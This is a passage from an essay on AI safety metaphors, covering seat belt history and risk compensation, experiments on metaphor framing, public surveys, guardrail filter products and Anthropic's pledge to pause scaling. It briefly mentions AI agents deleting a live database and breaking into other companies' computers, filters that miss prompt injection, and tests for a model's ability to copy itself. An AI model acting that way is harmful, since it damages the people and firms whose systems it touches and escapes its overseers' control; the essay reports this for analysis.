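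Laws requiring people to wear belts changed that. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first in 1970, according to *Mandatory vaccination and the ‘seat belt analogy’ argument*, and New York became the first American state to pass one in 1984. Germany had required people to wear belts since 1976, but only about 60 percent did so until the government introduced a fine of 40 marks in August 1984. The rate then rose to over 90 percent. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the US road safety agency, finds that the average American vehicle became safer only gradually, except for an abrupt improvement between 1984 and 1988, when millions of people started to use the belts already in their cars.

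### What the belt achieved

NHTSA's *Seat Belts and Child Restraints* estimates that wearing a lap and shoulder belt reduces the risk of death by 45 percent for people in the front seats of cars, and by 60 percent in light trucks. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) cites the agency's estimate that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of those lives. Technologies that protect people during a crash, including belts, accounted for at least 561,460, or 92 percent.

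The count covers only equipment built into vehicles, so it doesn't show that protection is better than prevention. Deaths per mile travelled fell by 81 percent over the period. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology alone would have cut the risk to 44 percent of its original level, and that everything else, including safer roads, less drunk driving and better medicine, would have cut it to 43 percent. Together they cut it to 19 percent (0.44 × 0.43).

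Belts also do least for the people who need them most. In 2022, 91.6 percent of Americans in front seats wore one during the day. If the rest crashed no more often and no harder than everybody else, they would account for

0.084 / (0.084 + 0.916 × 0.55) ≈ 14 percent

of deaths. But of the people who died in passenger vehicles in 2021 and whose belt use was known, half were not wearing one. Fewer people buckle up at night, which explains some of the gap, and people who ignore belts probably drive less carefully as well. Something similar could easily happen with AI, since a firm that never tests its backups is unlikely to be strict about what its agents may delete.

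### Whether protected people take more risks

Kahane's estimate of lives saved assumes that people would have driven the same way without the equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman had disputed that assumption forty years earlier, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Driving faster saves time but risks a crash, and a belt makes a crash less harmful, so a rational driver might respond to the protection by driving faster. Peltzman argued that this response cancelled out the benefit almost completely. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required devices, but Peltzman found no fall in total deaths, because the lives saved inside cars were offset by more pedestrian deaths.

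The effect, known as risk compensation, is easy to work out. Suppose that belts cut the harm to a car's occupants by 45 percent and that drivers respond by having 10 percent more crashes. An occupant's risk becomes

0.55 × 1.10 = 0.605

of what it was, so it still falls by about 40 percent. A pedestrian has no belt, and the pedestrian's risk rises by 10 percent. If 80 of every 100 deaths were inside cars and 20 outside, there would now be about 48 inside and 22 outside. The total falls by 30 percent, but not for everybody. For the total to stay at 100, crashes would have to rise by 56 percent, which is a great deal to expect from people who have merely put on a belt.

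Later studies mostly contradicted Peltzman. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) rejected his model and the data behind it. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some risk compensation, but the benefit of the equipment far outweighed it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for the theory, but also found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than the agency's figures implied.

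The most thorough test, *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022), reanalyzes Cohen and Einav's work with 22 more years of data. It compares states before and after they let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Deaths inside vehicles fell by 5 to 9 percent, much less than 45 percent, because a law changes the habits of only some people. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in most versions of the analysis. They did rise in a few, mainly when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states and looked at states that had tightened an existing law. Risk compensation from belts is therefore probably small, though it may not be zero. It may differ for other equipment, and the research reviewed in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* is mixed. In one study, men, but not women, cycled faster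 when they wore a helmet.

AI companies may respond more strongly to protection than drivers do, though nobody has measured this. A driver wearing a seat belt can still be hurt in a crash and so has good reason to fear one. A company whose insurer pays for all the damage has much less to fear, and it employs people to work out how much risk it can take.

### Who is inside the car

Seat belts did not protect the pedestrians in Peltzman's argument or the crowd at a speed record attempt on Staten Island in 1902, perhaps the first time anyone wore a belt in a car. The car crashed and killed two spectators, but its two drivers, who were strapped in, survived.

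A seat belt does not protect people outside the car, which is a problem for the metaphor. In February 2025 the journalist Kevin Roose wrote that regulating AI looked like "policymakers on horseback, struggling to install seatbelts on a passing Lamborghini". Nerlich (2025), in *When the world falls apart, enjoy a metaphor!*, admired the image for capturing how slow regulators are. One reader, Lorena Pérez Hernández, replied that "Seatbelts only protect those inside the Lamborghini", by which she meant AI companies and their owners. She added that the public needed somebody to chase the car down.

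She is right about the image, though a belt also protects other people. According to IIHS's *Seat belts*, a driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash is 137 percent higher if the passenger behind is unbelted, because the passenger flies forward. Similarly, a business that leaves its computers unprotected endangers others, since an attacker can use those computers to reach the next victim. Still, anyone who proposes a seat belt for AI should say who will wear it.

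### Seat belts for AI

The nearest equivalent to a seat belt is probably a backup of the data. It doesn't affect what an AI agent does, it is useful whatever caused the damage, and somebody has to make it before the accident. It protects whoever owns the data, but if the agent has also sent a customer's medical history to a stranger, restoring the file doesn't help the customer.

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new model to a few users first and returns to the old one if something goes wrong. Suppose the company has a million users and a fault harms 1 in 1,000 of them. If it starts with 1 percent of users, the fault harms about 10 people instead of 1,000, which is probably enough for somebody to notice. But a fault that harms 1 user in 100,000 will most likely harm nobody at this stage, and the company will continue the rollout without knowing about it. A developer also cannot reverse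 the release of an open-weight model.

Incident response corresponds to the ambulance and belongs in Haddon's bottom row. A team finds out what happened, limits the damage, warns the people affected and repairs what it can. Good records help, and *Towards guardrails, not guidelines*, by the AI company Imbue, calls for complete logs that nobody can alter. Countries have begun to discuss doing some of this together. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, an account of a panel in February 2026, reports that Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, described a common framework for reporting AI incidents. The framework could grow into an international response centre, though this is only an idea for now.

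Insurance and compensation change who pays for an accident. By themselves, they don't make it less likely or less damaging. Imbue gives the example of car insurance, which spares people most of the cost of suing after a crash. Insurance can also make accidents rarer if insurers charge careless companies more, but they need a record of past claims to set prices, and no such record exists for new kinds of AI. A large enough accident would bankrupt the insurer too.

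Finally, the owners of networks, hospitals and power grids can harden them against attacks and errors, for example by repairing known software flaws or keeping a way to run a plant by hand. Unlike most of the other measures, hardening protects people who never chose to use AI. But it also makes potential victims pay for their own protection, so a small hospital has to pay to defend itself against other people's agents. Hardening may still be wise, because no developer's filter can stop an attacker who uses an open-weight model.

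### Dawn Song's comparison

In May 2025 Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared AI safety measures to seat belts at a conference in Singapore. She argued that these "guard rails" will not stifle innovation, just as belts do not slow down the car industry (Tang, 2025, *Safety measures can spur AI's growth, not stifle it*). Belts had helped the industry advance, she said, by making people drive more confidently. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, similarly objects that people too often treat safety and innovation as being in tension (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*).

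The comparison fits backups, insurance and response teams well. They cost money, but a developer can arrange them while it builds the next model, as a carmaker can bolt in a belt without touching the engine. It fits staged rollouts less well, because most users have to wait. It doesn't fit testing that can block a release, filters that refuse whole subjects, or a compulsory wait between models. Some of these may be well worth having, but they work partly by slowing things down, and that is the entire purpose of the compulsory wait.

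Song uses the seat belt as an example, but an opponent of regulation would likely choose the red flag, another safety rule from the history of the car. In 1865 Britain required a man carrying a red flag to walk in front of any self-propelled vehicle, and Imbue blames the law for stunting the country's car industry for years. Whether a safety rule slows an industry depends on what the rule requires.

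Her remark about confident driving is harder to defend. If confident drivers drive faster, that is the behaviour Peltzman warned about, and it endangers pedestrians. The later studies suggest that belts changed driving very little, which strengthens the case for belts but weakens the claim that they make drivers more confident. She may have meant that safer cars attract more buyers. But carmakers in the 1950s believed that safety put buyers off, and they seemed to be right until public attitudes changed.

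### When nobody is left to protect

A seat belt helps only if the crash is survivable. Wittasek (2026) recalls in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* that in May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If that risk is real, no backup or insurance policy will reduce the harm of extinction, so the only option is to make it less likely.

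The history of the seat belt is also a poor guide to AI risk. Volvo used a year of collisions to prove its case, and American regulators used decades of them. Imbue thinks even the delay over belts led to innumerable deaths. A disaster that can happen only once would leave no data to learn from. Singapore's president made this point in Istana's *Transcript of Speech by President at the Asia Tech x Singapore*, comparing waiting to see how much harm AI does with waiting to see what lies beyond climate tipping points. Panellists at a Singapore summit in 2026 warned against waiting for a "Chernobyl moment", according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*.

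The usual reply is that most harm from AI consists of fraud, deleted files, bad advice and unfair decisions, which, unlike extinction, people can survive and often put right. Tang mentions an algorithm in American courts that wrongly marked defendants as likely to reoffend, at nearly twice the rate for black defendants as for white defendants. A court can correct the score and pay compensation, but it cannot give back a year in prison, so even harms like this are reversible only to a degree.

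Both sides can be right about their own kind of harm. They disagree about the probability of the irreversible kind, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much the value of protective measures depends on it. Suppose that recoverable accidents have a 10 percent chance of happening each year and do harm of 10, so the expected harm is 1 a year. An irreversible disaster does harm of 10,000. If its chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, it adds 10 to the expected harm, and protective measures that halve the recoverable harm reduce the total by less than 5 percent. Making the disaster a tenth less likely would reduce the total by twice as much. But if the chance of disaster is 1 in a million a year, it adds only 0.01, and the same protective measures remove nearly half of the total.

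Some measures help with both recoverable accidents and irreversible disasters. A hardened power grid limits the damage from an AI agent's mistakes, and it might also keep a severe attack from doing harm that a country cannot recover from. A company that fears irreversible disasters still needs backups, because it will have ordinary accidents in the meantime.

The table gives answers to the five questions for all four devices. Each device's name has several meanings in AI, so the column headings show which meaning applies.

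| | Guardrail (a filter) | Brake (a slowdown of the whole industry) | Kill switch (for a running system) | Seat belt (backups, response teams, hardening) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it act on? | One request or reply | Every leading developer | A system, or people's access to it | The people and property that AI might harm |
| When does it act? | While someone is using the model | Before developers build or release stronger models | Usually after trouble has begun | During or after the accident, if somebody prepared it beforehand |
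| Who operates it? | The company that runs the model | Governments, or companies bound by an agreement | Whoever controls the chips, network, account or software | Often the potential victims, sometimes insurers or the developer |
| What must somebody notice first? | The software must recognise the request as harmful | That AI is advancing faster than people can make it safe | That something is wrong, and where the system is running | Nothing for hardening; the damage itself for backups and response teams |
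| What remains if it fails? | Limits on permissions, closing the account, backups | Each company's own safeguards | The victims' own defences | Compensation, if anyone is left to pay it and receive it |

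## What experiments and surveys show about the effect on opinion

People who object to the word "guardrail" and people who would rather talk about seat belts both assume that the choice of metaphor affects what the public believes or wants done. A metaphor might only reveal an opinion the speaker already holds, or it might shift a listener's opinion slightly for a few minutes in an experiment, or it might shift public opinion for months or years, which is what would matter for law. Evidence for one of these possibilities is not evidence for the others, and the best-known experiments are about crime, not AI.

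### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, while the other half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both groups read the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years, and then wrote what Addison should do.

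Beforehand, 28 other people had said how they would deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. They would hunt the beast and cage or kill it. For the virus, they would look for the source, work on a vaccine and teach better hygiene. If the students reasoned from the metaphor, they should have proposed similar remedies for crime.

To some extent they did. Most people in both groups proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, but the share was 74 percent among those who read about a beast and 56 percent among those who read about a virus. The rest proposed reforms, such as reducing poverty or improving schools. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 15 students chose the metaphor, and most chose the statistics. In a second set of experiments, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky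 found the effect even in people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

Other experiments in the 2011 paper narrowed down the cause. Calling crime "a beast" instead of "a virus", with the rest of the report unchanged, raised the share of people who proposed enforcement from 54 to 71 percent. But the word had to describe crime. When people first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word, the two groups answered almost identically (64 and 65 percent).

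The metaphor also affected what people wanted to find out. Given four topics to choose from, 40 percent of those who read the beast metaphor wanted to investigate the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. This gap disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, which suggests that people use a metaphor to interpret what they read after it. If the same is true of AI, the guardrails metaphor will have more effect when a witness uses it at the start of testimony than at the end.

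### A plain "problem"

The 2011 experiments compared the two metaphors only with each other, so they could not show whether the beast metaphor made people harsher, the virus metaphor made them milder, or both. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a third version, "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without the crime report's other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their preferences both before and after reading.

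Steen and colleagues ran four experiments on describing crime as a beast or a virus, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The first had 253 participants in the Netherlands, and the others had 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States. Participants ranked five measures against crime, and the researchers scored each person's top two choices from 0 (both reforms) to 2 (both enforcement). In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 when crime was described as a beast, 1.09 when it was described as a virus and 1.10 when it was described simply as a problem.

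Reading the report raised the average score from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one, whichever wording people read. Being told about a crime wave seems to have made people want more policing. Steen and colleagues acknowledge that their materials may have contributed to this, because the report described a sudden outbreak of crime and three of the five measures counted as enforcement.

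One of those three was a neighbourhood watch, and the reply depended on how it was classified. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, had people rate each measure from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). The neighbourhood watch had scored 59 in 2011 but scored only 37 in 2014. Once they counted it as a reform, people who had read about a beast were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues and in a new one of their own. Under the old classification, the combined data showed that people who had read about a virus were more likely to choose enforcement. There was good reason to reclassify the answer, although the 2011 rating came from only 35 people. But the effect is fragile, because its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

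Thibodeau and Boroditsky then dropped the neighbourhood watch and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Of those who had read about a beast, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who had read about a virus. With some 260 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 8.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points. The gap between parties was nearly three times as large, with 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats choosing patrols, although Thibodeau and Boroditsky had written in 2011 that a metaphor could make more difference than party allegiance.

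They also object that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast", because the two words differ in vividness and emotional impact. The objection to the control is fair, but it also weakens their own explanation. If "beast" works because it is frightening, people may want more police without having reasoned about hunting. The same doubt applies to "kill switch", which is more alarming than "emergency shutdown" even to somebody who draws no comparison with a factory.

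### How large the average effect is

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) was the first large meta-analysis on this subject, combining the results of many studies into one estimate. It compared metaphors with literal wording and found a correlation of r = 0.07 with attitude change, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that wording is associated with about half of one percent of the variation in attitudes. A later meta-analysis, of studies from 2001 to 2015, found a correlation of 0.09.

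Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. They included only studies with a non-metaphorical version for comparison, which ruled out the crime experiments of 2011. They found an overall effect of d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary.

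It is easier to judge these numbers as changes in support for a policy. Suppose that exactly half the public supports a measure when somebody describes it plainly, and that opinions follow a bell curve. With a metaphor, support would be Φ(d), the share of the bell curve that lies below d. (To convert a correlation, d = 2r/√(1 − r²).)

| Meta-analysis | Comparison with plain wording | Effect | Support rises from 50% to about |
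|---|---|---|---|
| Sopory and Dillard | All metaphors | r = 0.07 | 56% |
| Sopory and Dillard | Metaphors under the best conditions | r = 0.42 | 82% |
| Brugman and colleagues | All metaphorical frames | d = 0.11 | 54% |
| Brugman and colleagues | Metaphorical words | d = 0.04 | 52% |
| Brugman and colleagues | Metaphorical concepts | d = 0.22 | 59% |

Metaphors worked best when a message used a single new one, early on, for something the audience already knew well. "Guardrail" is no longer new, and few people know AI safety measures well, so it fails to meet at least two of these conditions.

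A metaphorical concept can shape a whole message without any metaphorical words. Brugman and colleagues give the example of election news that treats politics as a game by focusing on who is ahead in the polls. Such a story also contains different facts from a story about the candidates' policies, so some of the effect probably comes from the facts. "AI needs guardrails" is a metaphor in words, a type that has almost no effect on average. An article that treats AI throughout as a race between companies would be closer to a metaphorical concept.

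Metaphorical words had a much larger effect on beliefs (d = 0.27) than on attitudes such as support for a policy (d = 0.03), and no significant effect on what people intended to do. This difference matters for safety metaphors because critics of "guardrail" worry mainly about beliefs. They fear that people will think a filter is more reliable than it is, which could happen without changing anyone's opinion of a bill. However, the estimate for beliefs comes from only 16 studies, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.48.

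All these figures may be somewhat too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In the data from Brugman and colleagues, the average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and books, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Different words for AI

Experiments on AI have mostly varied what people call the technology, not what they call the safeguards. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, showed each of 397 people one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". Participants rated the thing on six qualities, such as how complex and how controllable it was, and judged how well it would do thirteen tasks compared with a human. In a second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work. In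 one version, an "algorithm", an "automated system" or the like chose which machine part an employee should check. In another, it scored an employee's phone calls with customers. (Some participants read about a human manager instead.)

The terms affected, for example, how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. But a robot and a statistical model are different things, so people who trust them differently may be making a sensible inference rather than reacting to the word alone. The participants also knew little else about the system, which is when Langer and colleagues expect terms to matter most. A legislator who hears only that a company "has guardrails" is in much the same position.

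A more recent experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), gave people much more to read. It ran between January and May 2026 with 815 Americans and tested the view, held by many critics, that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), for example, argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that such descriptions influence both how people understand AI systems and which roles society gives them.

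Participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. One version described the models in human terms, saying that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", where the other version had "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The human terms made no substantial difference to their answers.

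A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and their views shifted substantially, which shows that the questions could detect a change of opinion. The result resembles Steen and colleagues' finding that the content of a crime report affected people but the metaphor did not. However, the alarming articles were also full of figurative language. One described AI as rivalling the power of nuclear weapons "with the clock ticking", so it is impossible to tell how much of the shift came from the facts and how much from the imagery.

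Hou and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect, and they do not rule one out. They had about 360 people for each style of writing across the two technologies combined. A simple comparison of two groups that size reliably detects only effects of about d = 0.2 or larger, which is five times the average effect for metaphorical words. Asking people the questions before and after reading makes the test more sensitive, but probably not five times more.

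### The public's own metaphors

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, instead asked people to supply the metaphors. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked 12,933 Americans, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months, in samples that matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group similar answers, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

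| Type of metaphor | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool | 10% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Assistant | 8% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Computer | 7% |
| Genie | 4% |
| Child | 4% |
| Animal | 2% |
| God | 1% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

Few of the common answers suggest danger. One participant compared AI to a car, but only to its engine, because "the more you put into it the more you get out of it". Another thought of a tame wolf, which is cool but could be dangerous. The wolf resembles the lion cub and the chimpanzee that Barnett complained about, so at least some of the public arrives at such comparisons without help from AI researchers. However, the question was about how AI works, so somebody who answered "calculator" may still worry about AI. The survey also doesn't show which safety measures, if any, people had in mind.

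People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief tended to trust it less and be less willing to use it. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor raised this to about 15 percent, and also adding software scores for how warm, competent and human-like the metaphors made AI seem raised it to 21 percent. The full set of factors explained 18 percent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI, up from 10 percent.

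This is reasonable evidence that metaphors reveal opinion, though most of the variation remains unexplained. It does not show that metaphors change opinion, because people who already trust a chatbot may call it a friend for that reason, and people who have lost work to AI may call it a thief. Cheng and colleagues say that their data cannot establish the direction of cause and effect. They also asked for the metaphor before asking about trust, so thinking of one may have influenced the later answers.

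### What a poll question leaves open

Polls about AI policy face a related problem, because people respond to the wording of the question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, asked: "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" People answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and support was broad. Those who thought AI very risky, and those who knew more about it, supported regulation more strongly, while political ideology made no difference.

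"Regulation" could mean a label on chatbots or a government power to stop a company from training a model. Someone could strongly agree that AI requires regulation and still oppose every bill a legislature considers. If the survey had asked whether AI "requires guardrails", the answers would have been just as hard to interpret, and a higher or lower number could have come from the metaphor or from people understanding the question differently.

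The survey's other method, a conjoint experiment, avoids some of this because people react to specific proposals, so researchers don't have to guess what "regulation" meant to them. Researchers show people invented policies with randomly varied features, then estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support.

Questions about shutting AI down have the same weakness. The survey by Hou and colleagues included the statement that, when AI is advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". Because of the word "may", people can agree whether they put the chance at one percent or think it nearly certain. Agreement also doesn't show that they want a kill switch, since the first group might think it unnecessary and the second might think it useless. Hou and colleagues also asked, "To what extent can testing an AI system prevent its use for harmful purposes?" Someone who answers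 "to a small extent" might want much more testing, or might think testing is a waste of money.

Pausing and slowing down are harder still to ask about, because they involve rivals. Consider three invented questions:

- Does AI need brakes?
- Should companies have to wait 60 days before using a new AI model to help build the next one?
- Should American companies have to wait 60 days, even if Chinese companies do not?

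I expect support to fall from each question to the next. But it would be wrong to report the first result as public support for a 60-day wait, or to attribute the gap between the first two results to the word "brakes", because the second question specifies a measure and a length of time that people can object to.

### An experiment on guardrails

None of these experiments compares "guardrails", "brakes", "kill switch" or "seat belts" with plain wording for the same AI measure. No published experiment seems to do so, though one would not be hard to design.

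Each metaphor needs its own plain counterpart. Some participants would read about a "guardrail" and others about a "filter", with the rest of the text identical. Other comparisons would pair "brake" with "waiting period" and "kill switch" with "emergency shutdown". Comparing the guardrail and kill switch groups with each other would not work, because they would be judging different measures. Another group could read about a "levee" instead of a guardrail, to test whether a less reassuring barrier leads people to different conclusions.

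The questions should cover support for the measure and beliefs about it, including how many of 100 harmful requests would get past it, whether it would slow companies down, and who has to act for it to work. If the critics of "guardrail" are right, people who read that word should guess that fewer requests get through than people who read "filter". Half of each group should also learn the true figure. If the gap disappears among them, the remedy is to publish error rates. If it remains, the metaphor affects people's guesses even when they know the true figure, which would be much more worrying.

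Such an experiment would need a lot of people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d, researchers need about

n = 16/d²

people in each group. For the average metaphorical frame (d = 0.11), that is about 1,300 per group, or nearly 8,000 for three metaphors and their plain counterparts. For the average metaphorical word (d = 0.04), it is 10,000 per group and 60,000 in all. Steen and colleagues designed their largest experiment to detect a d of about 0.2, so it could easily have missed an effect of average size. This may be part of the reason why small studies keep contradicting one another. Looking for an effect on beliefs would be much cheaper, since about 220 people per group would be enough if d really is 0.27.

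### Effects that last

All the experiments on crime and AI described here measured people's opinions immediately after they read a text. When studies in their meta-analysis had measured people repeatedly, Brugman and colleagues used only the first measurement. There is therefore almost no experimental evidence on whether metaphors have a lasting effect on public opinion.

The effect might be larger outside the laboratory. People may encounter the word "guardrails" hundreds of times, and small shifts in opinion could add up. If a metaphor also leads people to seek information that fits it, as in the experiment where they chose what to investigate, they may find more and more to confirm it. Politicians' metaphors may also be stronger. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors analysed by scholars of political language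 were typically more negative and extreme than those tested in experiments.

The effect may also be smaller outside experiments. Participants in experiments read carefully because they are being paid or tested, and Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who failed a comprehension test. Most people skim the news and soon forget an article's wording. Much the same people also hear both a senator talk about guardrails and a critic talk about red flags and regulatory capture, so the effects may partly cancel out.

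Changes over time don't help much in deciding between these possibilities. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that after Ronald Reagan declared a "war on drugs" in the 1980s, prison sentences grew longer and the American imprisonment rate more than quadrupled. But a government that already wanted longer sentences would naturally talk of war. In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, the share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34 percent over the period, and comparisons with a friend or a teacher became more common. Many people were using chatbots for the first time during those months, and talking with a program may have made them think of a friend. Similarly, if support for slowing AI down rose in the second half of 2026, the talk of brakes might have contributed, but so might the fact that AI agents had just broken into other companies' computers.

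To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more, recording the metaphors they encounter and their experience with AI, and see which changes first. Cheng and colleagues recommend repeated surveys of the same people. Researchers could go further with an experiment, sending everyone the same weekly news summary except that a random half would read "guardrails" wherever the others read "filters" or "rules".

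## How companies use the words and what they do

People can compare a company's words with what it does next. Firms that buy AI mostly encounter "guardrails" as a product for sale. Firms that build AI use the word, along with talk of pausing and slowing down, to describe promises about their own conduct.

### Guardrails as a product

In April 2023 the chip maker NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, free software that a business could put between a chatbot and its customers. Programmers could use it to keep the chatbot on its subject, screen out unsuitable answers and limit which other programs it connected to. Over the next two years the big cloud companies released similar filters. Amazon named its service Bedrock Guardrails and Google named its service Model Armor, while Microsoft used a more literal name, Azure AI Content Safety.

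Suppose a bank doesn't want its chatbot to recommend shares. With a product like Amazon's, an employee describes "investment advice" in a sentence or two, adds a few examples and writes the message customers see when the filter blocks something. The bank therefore decides what the vendor's filter should block. If the description leaves out pensions, pension advice may well get through even though the product is working as designed.

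Amazon's documentation describes limits that the product's name does not suggest. In 2025 its user guide said that one feature, which checks whether an answer matches its source documents, did not support conversational chatbots. It also warned that another feature, which uses formal logic to test answers against a company's written rules, does not protect against prompt injection. The buyer still has to decide which records an agent may change, and somebody has to deal with customers who get wrong answers.

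The buyer should also test the filter on its own traffic. If a filter misses a share p of attacks, the chance that it blocks n test attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

n ≈ 3/p.

If a bank tries 100 attacks and the filter blocks them all, the bank can be fairly confident only that the filter misses fewer than about 3 in 100. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the bank would need to try about 3,000 attacks without a miss, and those attacks would have to resemble the ones real people will try.

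Nobody seems to have surveyed managers on what they think their guardrails do, so it is hard to say how many buyers know any of this.

### Whether to drop the word

In June 2026 staff at dxw, a digital agency, argued on Slack about whether to stop saying "guardrails" to clients. Those who wanted to drop the word pointed out that when a motorway barrier fails, people can usually see where it broke. An AI guardrail may be only an instruction in capital letters, or a second AI that checks the first. The client feels safe without knowing how likely the measure is to fail, and may discover the weakness when an AI deletes a live database. The agency already talks to clients about threats, how much risk they will accept and what each protection costs, and these staff wanted to discuss AI in the same way.

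Their colleagues replied that physical guardrails are imperfect too. People can climb over balcony guardrails, and motorway barriers corrode. They added that fighting the word may be a waste of effort, since it is in the dictionary and everybody uses it. Both sides agreed that no metaphor should replace an honest account of the risks.

The balcony example partly supports the case for dropping the word "guardrails", because a client can't see how good a filter is the way someone leaning on a balcony rail can see how high it is. Wasted effort is a good argument against trying to reform the whole industry's vocabulary, but an agency can change its own proposals with almost no effort. It could say "guardrails" in conversation and, in the contract, name the measure and state how many test attacks it missed.

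### Planning for a shutdown

Buyers also have to think about the kill switch, because somebody else controls it. When Claude Fable 5 went offline in June, the news digest item *Washington pulls Claude's foreign plug* (2026) endorsed the advice to "own your evals and your knowledge layer so you can swap models freely". Evals test how well a model does a firm's own tasks, and the knowledge layer is roughly the store of documents and data the firm feeds to the model. A firm that keeps both can connect a different model and check within hours whether it does those tasks well.

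By October this had become ordinary business advice. McEachran (2026) wrote in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, an article in the trade publication IT Pro, that organisations must have a plan for a shutdown because one could disrupt daily work around the world. A series of bills in Congress prompted the article, but the Fable episode had shown that a shutdown can happen without a new law.

The disruption can last much longer than the shutdown. An insurer might receive 2,000 claims a day and process them with a hosted model, while its staff can handle only 500 by hand. If the model were unavailable for 19 days, the length of the Fable outage, the backlog would reach 28,500 claims. If the model could process 2,500 claims a day once it returned, the backlog would shrink by 500 a day and take another 57 days to clear. Had the insurer switched to a second model with the same capacity after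 two days, the backlog would have been 3,000 claims and taken six days to clear.

A second supplier helps only if the same event doesn't stop both. A US government order could cover two American companies at once, whereas an open-weight model on the insurer's own computers would keep running. But the replacement will refuse different things, so the insurer has to repeat its safety tests as well as its quality tests, and should do so before an emergency.

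### A promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards. The levels were loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive on its own. By catastrophe, Anthropic (2023) meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

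Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" or delay releasing new models if its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The policy described the levels as "safety guardrails", but a rule that stops work under a stated condition is closer to a brake. It resembles the emergency brake in a lift, except that a model's test results trigger it instead of the lift's speed.

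Anthropic also said it would measure the risk from its models against a background that excluded other companies' models. In a footnote, it explained that a dangerous model from a competitor would not make a dangerous model from Anthropic acceptable, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

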